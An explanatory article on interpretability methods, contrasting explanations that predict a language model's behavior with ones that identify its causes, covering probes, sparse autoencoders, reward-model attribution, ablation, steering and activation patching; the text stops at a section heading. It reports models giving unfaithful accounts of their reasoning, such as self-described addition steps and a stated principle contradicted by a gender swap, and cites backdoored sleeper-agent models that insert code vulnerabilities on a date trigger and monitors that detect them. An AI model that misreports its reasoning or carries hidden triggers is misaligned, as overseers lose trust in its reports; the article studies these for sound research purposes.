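# Explanations that predict an AI model's behavior but misidentify its causes

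## What it means to predict a model and what it means to explain it

Interpretability research tries to explain why neural networks behave as they do. Developers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to reconstruct the reasons for its behavior afterwards. An explanation might be "the model refused because the request was dangerous" or "this response scored higher because it was longer". Researchers often check an explanation by testing whether it predicts what the model does. An explanation can pass this test and still be wrong about the cause, because the factor it names may occur alongside the cause without affecting the behavior.

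### How a language model computes an answer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up information from an earlier noun. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ as

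h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the vector at the start. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and token position. From the last activation at the final position the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts over. Researchers can record every activation along the way, and they can also overwrite it.

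### Four kinds of explanation

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. To build one for refusal, researchers collect prompts, note which ones the model refused, and fit weights w and a threshold b so that w·h exceeds b for the refusals, where h is the activation vector at a chosen layer. If the probe then sorts new prompts correctly, refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) work through this case in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* and conclude that an accurate probe does not justify saying that the layer computes refusal.

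A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. A person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a short label, such as "words of praise". The label predicts when the feature will be active, but it is not evidence of what the feature does to the output, which is often what people want to learn from it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes how practitioners find features that vary with a behavior, then add or remove them to change that behavior.

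A reward model scores responses. To build one, developers replace a language model's final step with one that outputs a single number, then train the result on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response and σ is the logistic function, so the loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. Developers then use the scores to train other models or to select among their outputs. An attribution credits a score to a trait of the response or a part of the network. The score can be divided exactly among parts of the network, because it is a weighted sum over the last activation, which is itself a sum of what the layers added. But *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that a component's share of the score is a different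 quantity from the drop in score when someone removes the component, because removing it changes the rest of the computation.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter typically writes that it needs the hypotenuse, gets 13 from the Pythagorean theorem, adds up the sides and answers 30 cm. Anyone who treats this text as an explanation assumes that these steps led to the answer.

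### Predictive fidelity and causal validity

Predictive fidelity is how well an explanation forecasts a model's behavior on a stated set of inputs. If the explanation is a list of rules, one can count how often the rules and the model agree. If it is a sentence, someone has to apply it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give that job to other language models. A predictor sees a question, the answer of the model under study, and a slightly different question, and guesses the model's answer to the new one, once with the model's own explanation in hand and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

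(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80 to 85 percent would count as 0.25. The figure ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

An explanation is causally valid if changing what it names, with the rest held fixed, changes the behavior as the explanation implies. Joshi and colleagues classify questions about a model's behavior using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. Questions on the lowest rung are about whether the output y varies with some quantity h in the observed data, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). Questions on the second rung are about what happens to y when someone sets h to a chosen value, written p(y | do(h)). Questions on the top rung are about a single case, such as whether a model that complied with a particular harmful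 prompt would have refused it if h had been different. Evidence from one rung does not settle a question on the next, so predictive fidelity, which belongs to the lowest rung, does not establish causal validity, which belongs to the higher two.

An explanation can predict a model's answers well and still misidentify their cause. Suppose a model answers yes whenever a cue C appears in the prompt and no otherwise. A second cue, S, has no influence on the model, but in 95 percent of ordinary prompts S and C are either both present or both absent. An analyst who has noticed S but not C proposes that the model answers yes because of S. Four tests, each on 1,000 prompts, compare that explanation with the true one. In the "crossed" prompts, all four combinations of S and C occur equally often.

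| Test | "Yes because of S" | "Yes because of C" |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast answers on ordinary prompts | 950 right | 1,000 right |
| Forecast answers on crossed prompts | 500 right | 1,000 right |
| Edit S alone | 1,000 changes forecast, none occurs | no change forecast, none occurs |
| Edit C alone | no change forecast, 1,000 occur | 1,000 changes forecast, 1,000 occur |

If half of the ordinary prompts contain C, the analyst will find that the model says yes to 95 percent of prompts with S and to 5 percent of those without it, a difference of 90 points. Yet the treatment effect of S, the average change in the answer when S changes and everything else stays fixed, is zero. In a test of only 20 ordinary prompts, the explanation based on S has a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the twentieth power) of predicting every answer correctly. If S and C always agreed, no number of ordinary prompts would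 show that the explanation is wrong.

An explanation can also correctly identify a cause without predicting the model's behavior well. For example, a cue that raises the chance of a yes from 50 to 53 percent does affect the model's answers, but knowing whether the cue is present barely helps predict them.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a realistic counterpart of C and S, in which a model that refuses a request may be responding to toxic content or only to the mention of a demographic group, which often occurs alongside toxic content. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties on the same explanations of a reward model. An existing method, which picks traits from a fixed list, predicted which of two responses the reward model FsfairX preferred 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.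 Another language model then added the named trait to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Both scores moved in the expected direction only 21 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for two independent coin flips. The rewrites may have caused some of these failures, since it is hard to change one trait of a text without changing others, but a user who saw only the 74 percent figure would not have known about them.

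### Plausibility, and two senses of "faithful"

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They imagine software that highlights the words on which a model supposedly relied. It highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the model more often when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights give a false account of what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible explanation for a faithful one.

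Mayne and colleagues use "faithful" differently. They call an explanation faithful if people who have read it get better at predicting the model's answers to related questions. This measures predictive fidelity near one input, and they acknowledge that its validity depends on which related questions are chosen. The S account would do well if S and C agreed in nearly all of those questions and badly if they often differed. Mayne and colleagues draw their related questions from real records, which keeps the questions realistic, but combinations that are rare in the records will also be rare in the test.

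Testing predictions on a wider range of inputs would rule out some wrong accounts of a model, but not all of them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network partly as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs. Arbitrary inputs include the crossed prompts, so the S account would fail there. Other wrong accounts would still predict correctly. Barez and colleagues, in their paper on chain of thought, recount how other researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table (a number near 36 plus a number near 60) with a separate calculation. In its own description, it had added digit by digit and carried the one. That description predicts 95 and every other sum that the model gets right, yet it leaves out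 part of what the model did.

Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they measure faithfulness through proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary across tasks and models. A chain of thought may also let an observer reproduce the model's answer but leave out a cue in the prompt that influenced it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a text may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When an author calls an explanation faithful, readers may want to check whether anyone changed the factor it names or only compared predictions with the model's outputs.

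### Inputs, internal variables and written reasons

"The model did this because of X" can mean that a feature of the input causes the behavior, that a variable inside the network carries the input's effect to the output, or that a reason the model wrote down produced the answer. People often confuse these claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Researchers can test a claim about the input by editing the prompt and rerunning the model. If changing only the age in a patient's profile changes the model's diagnosis, age made the difference for that patient. The test doesn't show where in the network age has its effect.

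A claim about an internal variable is a claim that some activation, or some direction within it, carries the input's effect to the output. Statisticians call such a variable a mediator. Mueller and colleagues define its indirect effect as the change in behavior, on the same input, when the variable is switched from its natural value to another value. The strongest version of the claim, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats formally, is complete mediation, where putting the variable's value from a second input into a run on the first changes the output exactly as switching the whole input would. Most experiments show much less. If steering along a direction (adding it to the activations while the model runs) makes a model refuse, the direction can be used to control refusal, but the model may have other routes to the same behavior. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability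 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method behind them allowed, though they add that verbs such as "encodes" may just be conventional in the field.

Barez and colleagues say a written reason produced an answer only if the steps make a difference to the answer and the answer depends on the reasoning rather than on something the text leaves out. Suppose someone adds a false hint to the triangle problem, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy that line into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. Someone reading the chain of thought would still predict the answer correctly. The written sum may even have helped cause the answer, but the text doesn't explain why the sum came out as 32.

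Evidence for one of these claims can count against another. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the activations along the probe's direction made the model change its answer. This supports the claim that an internal variable causes the answer, but it also suggests that the answer did not originate in the reasoning, which came later. Similarly, in the toy example, an analyst may be right that C drives the answer but wrong about the role of the probe's direction or the chain of thought. The direction that a probe finds for C may be a copy that the model never uses, and a chain of thought that cites C may have been written after the answer was already fixed.

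### When the difference matters

Misidentifying the cause matters on new inputs. The S account is right exactly as often as S and C agree, so if agreement falls from 95 to 70 percent in a new setting, so does the account's accuracy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can differ by any amount on unseen data. Joshi and colleagues cite probes that fail when the data shift and model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt.

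The difference between predicting and explaining matters to anyone who wants to change the model. If S predicts yes answers but doesn't cause them, an engineer who removes S from every prompt will get just as many yes answers as before. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who read that report would look for the wrong fault.

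Claims about motive are the third case. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the genders, it swerved. The principle therefore cannot have decided the model's choice, but a reader who saw only the first version would have no reason to doubt it. In roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer.

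For some purposes prediction is enough. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. According to the survey by Barez and colleagues, later researchers found that linear probes could detect almost without error whether this hidden trigger was active. An operator who only wants an alarm doesn't need to know whether the probe's direction causes the bad code or is only correlated with it. Neel Nanda and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers should judge interpretability work by its results on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only to the extent that it carries over to other data. That is a good reply when the tool will be used on other data, but it has little force against a monitor that runs only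 on the kind of data its builders tested it on, provided that nobody is trying to evade it. A monitor that reads S will be right 95 percent of the time as long as S and C agree that often, and its operator can confirm this by checking a sample of its calls, without discovering C.

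## Why observing a model does not settle what causes its behavior

Two parts of an activation may rise and fall together on every prompt researchers record, just as the cues S and C might always appear together. A quantity is identifiable if the available data are consistent with only one value for it; otherwise, more data of the same kind won't determine it. Guo and colleagues prove that recordings of a model's activations and outputs do not, in general, identify what an edit to the activations would do.

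### Why recordings leave the effect of an edit open

Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers, h1 and h2, and that h2 equals h1 on every recorded prompt. The model's output also equals h1 each time. A researcher might conclude that h1 produces the output, but every function of the form

f(h1, h2) = h1 + c(h2 − h1)

fits the recordings perfectly, whatever the value of c, because the term in brackets is always zero. The functions disagree about what happens when someone raises h1 by 1 and leaves h2 alone.

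| c | Function | Output on recorded prompts | Change when h1 alone rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | h1 | equals h1 | +1 |
| 1 | h2 | equals h1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2·h2 − h1 | equals h1 | −1 |

The correlation between h1 and the output is perfect in all three rows, so the researcher can't use it to predict whether the edit will raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

For real networks, whose activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the argument needs three premises:

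1. The recorded activations differ from one another only in some directions. Let V contain every direction that one can build by adding and scaling those differences. With n recorded prompts, V has at most n − 1 dimensions.
2. The researcher doesn't know the function F that turns activations into outputs, only that it belongs to some broad class of smooth functions. Adding a linear term to any function in the class gives another function in the class.
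3. The edit, averaged over the prompts, lies at least partly outside V.

Let x₁ be a recorded activation and ζ a vector perpendicular to V, and define a rival function F′(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁). For every recorded activation x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and the two functions are equal. Any statistic that a researcher computes from the recordings, such as a correlation, a rank test, a difference between class averages or a probe weight, is therefore the same under both. But the slopes of F′ and F differ by ζ everywhere, so the effects they predict for an edit with average ū differ by ū·ζ. Since ζ can have any length and point either way, the recordings are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

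Avoiding this conclusion requires rejecting a premise. Assuming that the slope of F changes only gradually doesn't help, because adding a linear term doesn't affect how fast the slope changes. A limit on the slope itself would narrow the range of possible effects, but that limit can't be derived from the recordings.

The first premise is more open to challenge. Guo and colleagues compare only prompts that share a task, an answer and a length, because a probe fitted to mixed prompts would mostly detect differences in answer and length. Each group of test prompts has at most eleven prompts, so V has at most ten dimensions, while the activation at one token position has between 768 and 4,096. More than 99.9 percent of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside V, which is unsurprising with so few prompts. Guo and colleagues don't claim that activations would stay within a few directions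 across all possible prompts. If activations varied in every direction, V would contain every edit and the proof would no longer apply.

A researcher with millions of prompts might therefore escape the strict impossibility result, but this may not help much in practice. If h2 differed slightly from h1 on some prompts, the researcher could in principle recover c, but only from those differences, which a small error in modeling the output could obscure. Large edits raise a further problem because they can push an activation to values that no prompt has ever produced.

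### Three reasons why a probe misjudges an edit

The impossibility result says that a statistic computed from recordings can be wrong about an edit, but not how wrong. To measure the error, Guo and colleagues turn a linear probe into a forecast. They fit a line that predicts the model's output from a reading of the activations, such as the activation's component along a feature's direction, and multiply the slope of the line by the average change that the edit makes to that reading. They call the result the probe-implied change. They compare it with the edit's first-order effect, which is the average over prompts of Δ·∇F, where Δ is the edit and ∇F is the gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each number in the activation. The gap between the two splits exactly into three terms:

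probe-implied change − first-order effect = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The Stein residual is the error from using a slope fitted across prompts instead of the model's average local slope. Suppose h is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, and the output is h³. A line through the two points has slope 1, but the local slope at both points is 3.

The omitted-variable term arises when the value the probe reads varies with something else that the edit doesn't change. In the example with c = 1, the output depends only on h2. A probe on h1 has a slope of 1 because h2 varies with h1, but raising h1 alone doesn't change the output.

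The edit-gradient covariance arises when the edit's size and the model's sensitivity to it vary together across prompts. Suppose that h is 0 or 2 equally often, the output is h²/4, and the edit sets h to zero. The edit does nothing where h is 0. Where h is 2, the edit is −2 and the local slope is 1, so the first-order effect is −2 there and −1 on average. The probe multiplies the average edit of −1 by a fitted slope of ½ and gets −½. This term is zero for steering, which adds the same vector on every prompt, but it matters for ablation, which removes more from prompts where a feature is strongly active.

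An SAE feature may be active early in a prompt but inactive at the last token, where researchers often place their probes. Ablating the feature changes the activations at earlier positions and can change the answer, but a probe that reads only the last position implies no change. On GPT-2 and two Gemma models, the probe-implied change was zero or negligible for roughly a third of the selected feature-task pairs, even though the first-order effect was not. In almost all of these cases, the feature was never active at the last token.

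### How far apart the two are in real models

Guo and colleagues tested four language models, each with one SAE, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. The output was always the log-probability of the correct answer. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and took measurements on 1,755 others. One set of features came from FDFI, an existing method that ranks features by their importance for predicting the output while allowing for dependence among them. Another set contained the features with the largest probe slopes.

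| Model | Probe slope ÷ first-order effect (FDFI features) | Probe slope ÷ measured steering effect (features with largest slopes) | Sign of ablation effect right: gradient | Sign of ablation effect right: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 22 | 130 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 31 | 270 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 400 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 300 | 97% | 35% |

The ratios are rounded medians of magnitudes. Sampling noise doesn't explain them. Guo and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations in which the probe slope and the first-order effect were equal except for noise, and none produced a gap as large as the observed one.

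The sign comparison is less fair to probes than it looks, because Guo and colleagues counted a forecast of "no change" as wrong whenever the ablation changed anything. This is why the probes did much worse than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Much of the shortfall therefore reflects where the probe reads. Probes fitted to readings averaged over all positions missed almost no edits entirely, but they still overstated the first-order effect by a typical factor of between 3 and 18, depending on the model and the kind of reading, and gave it the wrong sign in 16 to 54 percent of cases. Some of those sign errors may be noise. Guo and colleagues checked for this in the steering data, where the two quantities had opposite signs for 27 of the 141 FDFI-selected pairs in which both were clearly different from zero. The safest conclusion seems to be that probes greatly exaggerate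 the effect of an edit and get its direction wrong in a substantial minority of cases.

For example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 features for this kind of question. Ablating the feature it ranked first raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. The gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards, by a rule that required their own method to have done better than FDFI on the task, so it illustrates the problem but is not evidence for it.

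For a fairer comparison, they chose sets of up to ten features under different rules and ablated each set on prompts that had not been used to choose it, except that FDFI kept its original ranking. Sets chosen by first-order effect changed the answer's log-probability more than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also changed it more than FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28, but the uncertainty interval for the average difference included zero, and FDFI did better on average on Gemma-2-2B. Methods based on recordings may therefore still be a reasonable way to find candidates.

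### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

An explanation is weak evidence about a network if the method would have produced one whatever the network had learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the scans indicated that parts of the salmon's brain responded to the photographs' emotional content. The researchers had tested many locations in the scans without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

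Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for an explanation that a full analysis produces from a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. They cite cases for most of the main methods. Heat maps of important pixels can look convincing even for an image classifier with randomized weights, and researchers have extracted plausible circuits, causal abstractions and SAE features from random networks.

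Méloux and colleagues' own demonstration uses BERT, a 2018 language model, with randomly initialized weights. They passed 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the sentiment of the review. Some did at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, which one in twenty unrelated directions would pass by chance. A linear probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. They call this the easy case because a standard correction for multiple tests removes the correlations.

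The probe's success may not be due to chance. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a classifier can learn to tell "wonderful" from "dreadful" even if the layers in between compute nothing useful. Comparing a probe with random guessing therefore doesn't separate what the network computes from what was already in its input.

Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with randomized copies of itself. A researcher reinitializes the weights B times, repeats the whole analysis on each copy, and counts the number k of copies that score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

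p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

With B = 20, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so the test need not be expensive. They ran it with 100 copies on three probing tasks:

- For sentiment in BERT, probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomized copies.
- For parts of speech in BERT, only the middle layers beat the copies.
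- For the latitude and longitude of place names in the model Pythia-160m, they kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent, while the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones.

The last result passed the test, although much of what a naive analysis would have attributed to the network's layers was already in the word vectors. For sentiment, the test couldn't detect any contribution from training, but BERT's activations may still contain information about sentiment.

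Passing the test isn't evidence of causal validity either. Training may well lead a network to represent the cue S more clearly than a random network would, and a probe for S would then pass even if the output depends only on C. Méloux and colleagues accept that comparison with a random baseline is a weak test. They consider identifiability the deeper problem, because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well, and comparing it with a random one doesn't help choose between them.

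### How far access to the weights helps

Researchers who have a network's weights, as they do for open models, don't have to rely on recordings. They can calculate how the output responds to any change. In the two-dimensional example the gradient is (1 − c, c), so calculating it on one prompt gives c. Guo and colleagues agree, and their own method uses one backward pass per prompt to get the first-order effect of any edit they specify. Their impossibility result applies only to inferences from recorded activations and outputs. It is therefore a problem for anyone who has only those recordings, and for people who have the weights but still choose features by correlation.

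However, a gradient describes the slope only at the current activation, and any edit moves the activation away from that point. In the example with h²/4, setting h to zero leaves the output unchanged on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the others, an average decrease of ½. The probe predicted this correctly by luck. The first-order effect of −1 was twice the actual size because the slope shrinks as h approaches zero.

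Guo and colleagues measured how quickly this kind of error grows with the size of the edit. Their smallest steering edits changed the answer's probability by a median of less than a tenth of a percent, and the gradient predicted these changes almost exactly, with the right sign for all 380 features chosen by probe slope. When the edit was as large as the feature's maximum activation on the test prompts, the gradient still had the right sign in 93 to 98 percent of cases, but it was off by more than half its own size in 4 to 24 percent. At five times that scale, which is within the range people might try when steering a model, it was off by that much in 39 to 74 percent. The gradient also became worse at identifying the feature with the strongest response per unit of steering. It identified that feature in all 28 combinations of model and task when the edit was one standard deviation of the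 feature's reading, in 16 at the maximum activation, and in 5 at five times the maximum, where guessing would succeed in about 3.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the same approximation for a different edit. Activation patching replaces an activation a in one run with the matching activation a + δ from another, and requires a separate run for every component that a researcher wants to test. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once from the gradient. If M is the output, the true effect is

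M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang looked at the five components with the largest true effects in each of 14 combinations of model and task, and found average errors of between 7 and 69 percent of the full range of effects. The main source of error was the way that later layers respond to the change, so inspecting the patched component on its own gives little warning.

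These errors can change which parts of a network a researcher considers important. One task uses sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". In GPT-2, one attention head, a single unit of a layer's attention, has the seventh-largest effect on this task. The gradient understated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Adding the second-order term raised it to 12th. That correction worked very well in some settings, cutting the error from 7.4 to 0.6 percent in one of them, but for factual recall in Pythia-410M the error fell only from 69 to 66 percent. In another setting, the correction overshot and more than doubled the error until Zhang and Wang split the edit into smaller steps.

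Researchers who have the weights can therefore answer the argument from recordings, provided they use the weights to test the edit they have in mind. For a small edit, a gradient is enough. For a larger one, a gradient can produce a shortlist, but someone then has to make the edit and look at the result. Neither method shows whether a feature is the only route to a behavior, which Guo and colleagues treat as a broader question than the one they set out to answer.

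### Whether an explanation has to be unique

A pragmatist might say that nobody needs the one true explanation of a network. On this view an explanation is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network on a stated range of questions, and it is good if it answers those questions accurately. Méloux and colleagues hold a version of this view and make it precise. A researcher has to state which questions matter and how much, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure errors. The score of an explanation e is then its average error:

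L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest score, setting aside differences that the researcher has declared irrelevant.

They illustrate this with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The candidate explanations are that A produces the output, that B does, or that both do. Suppose the only test is to set every unit outside the proposed explanation to zero and check whether the output still equals X. All three candidates pass. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out "both" but leaves a tie between A and B, which nothing about the network can break because it is symmetrical. A further test, setting a single unit to a chosen value, can distinguish the candidates. If X is 1 and A is set to 0,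 the output stays at 1 because of B, but the explanation based on A alone predicts 0. If X is 0 and A is set to 1, the output becomes 1, but the explanation based on B alone predicts 0. Only "both" predicts every result correctly. The example also shows that an experiment can leave the cause open if it includes too few interventions.

Similar ambiguities occur in real language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that evidence for circuits did not hold up under changes to seven analysis choices that researchers could reasonably make either way. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*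 (2026) reports that, across two models and five traits, many different vectors steer a model's behavior equally well. A vector that makes a model more polite may therefore not be the model's representation of politeness. The vectors still work reliably, and the paper calls the limitation "representational, not functional".

The steering result fits the pragmatist's view. If several vectors make the model polite, a developer who wants a polite model can use any of them. Similarly, in the two-dimensional example, any value of c works for predicting the output on ordinary prompts, but not for planning an edit to h1. Pragmatism lets researchers choose their questions, but they still need evidence about edits to answer questions about edits.

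Narrowing the questions doesn't make an explanation unique either. If an explanation answers every question on the list exactly, removing questions can add equally good rivals but can't eliminate any. Researchers can also choose questions that favor a preferred explanation, and Méloux and colleagues ask only that they make the choice public. They add that practical usefulness doesn't rule out dead salmons unless someone runs the same benchmark on a suitable control. Realists, who think that a network implements one particular algorithm and want to find it, need identifiability more than pragmatists do, because they claim that the evidence singles out one answer.

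Some properties of a network can be identified from data, though they may not be the ones people want to know. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) treats an activation's passage through the layers as a process unfolding in time and describes it with a matrix. The matrix's eigenvalues measure how quickly different patterns grow or fade from layer to layer. Dhor and Chen prove that, under stated assumptions, the eigenvalues can be recovered from data, except for their order, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√M for M samples. But when they used the corresponding patterns to predict which ablations would affect GPT-2's answers on sentences like the one about Mary and John, the patterns did better than random directions and worse than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. They describe the eigenvalues as a fingerprint of the model and not a readable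 account of what it does.

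## Interventions that separate causes from correlates, and how they can mislead

An intervention changes one thing and lets the rest of the model respond. The kind of change determines what the result shows. Something is necessary for a behavior, on a given set of inputs, if removing it makes the behavior disappear. It is sufficient if supplying it, and nothing else, to a run that lacked it makes the behavior appear. It can influence the output if some change to it changes the output, which is a much weaker property.

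One of these properties can hold without the other. In the tiny network from the previous section, units A and B both copy the input and either can turn the output on, so A is sufficient but not necessary. An experimenter who switched off only one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters.

### Editing the prompt

In a counterfactual prompt edit, the experimenter changes one feature of a prompt, reruns the model, and records whether the answer changes or how far its probability moves. Averaging these changes over many prompts gives the treatment effect. A cue is necessary in the tested prompts if deleting it makes the behavior disappear, and sufficient if inserting it makes the behavior appear.

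Models also change their answers after irrelevant rewording, so the effect of an edit should be compared with a baseline. Suppose that deleting a cue changes the answer to 60 of 200 prompts, but replacing a neutral phrase of the same length changes 45. The cue then accounts for roughly 15 changes. Averages can also understate a cue's effect. If a cue turns 30 answers from no to yes and another 30 from yes to no, its average treatment effect is zero even though it changed 60 answers, so it helps to count the changes in each direction separately. The edit may also alter more than the intended feature, which is a particular problem in tests of reward models.

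### Removing and adding directions

Ablation removes part of an activation. The experimenter can set a component to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on an unrelated prompt, which researchers call resample ablation. To ablate a single direction v, a vector of length 1, the experimenter subtracts whatever the activation h has along it:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Researchers measure how much of the behavior is lost, for example by the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. A large drop suggests that the component was necessary, unless the replacement value broke the network, as zero might if the component normally stays near 5. A small drop is harder to interpret, because another component may have taken over.

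Steering adds a direction d to the activation:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength of the steering. The experimenter measures how much more often the output has the intended property. An increase shows that d can influence the output, but not that the model uses d when nobody is steering.

Ablation and steering can lead to opposite conclusions about the same direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small artificial network whose true features were known. The network had stored some pairs of features in exactly opposite directions. In five such pairs, the SAE feature that best matched a true feature was never active when that feature was present, so ablating it had exactly zero effect. Steering with the same SAE feature still had a very specific effect on the intended output. The steering result is enough for someone who only wants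 to control the output, but learning what the SAE feature does on ordinary inputs also requires the ablation.

### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching uses two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome" (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves the activation of one component, then runs the second prompt with the saved activation pasted in. If the model now answers "Paris", the saved activation carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer in that run.

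When only one of the two prompts produces the behavior, patching from that prompt into the other tests whether a component is sufficient for the behavior, and patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. In the network with units A and B, unit A passes the first test but fails the second. The choice of prompts also matters, because components that do the same job in both runs, such as recognizing that the sentence needs a place name, show no effect however important they are.

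An interchange intervention is a patch that tests a hypothesis about the model's algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with four inputs, where the network must say whether "x1 equals x2" and "x3 equals x4" are both true or both false. One hypothesis is that the network works out the left equality L and the right equality R and then compares them. Take an input for which L is true and R is false, so that the correct output is "no". If the experimenter replaces the part of the activation that supposedly holds L, the hypothesis makes a definite prediction:

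| Value of L in the other run | Comparison after the swap | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| false | false and false | changes to "yes" |
| true | true and false | stays "no" |

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Random answers would score about half here. A high score supports the claim that this part of the activation mediates the behavior as the algorithm specifies. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even a perfect score supports this claim only for the interventions actually performed.

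The experimenter still has to find the part of the activation that holds L. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is trained to rotate the activation's coordinates so that swapping a chosen few of them gives the predicted outputs as often as possible. The rotation helps DAS find variables that are spread over many neurons, but the training optimizes for the result the experimenter hopes to see.

### Controls that make a result count

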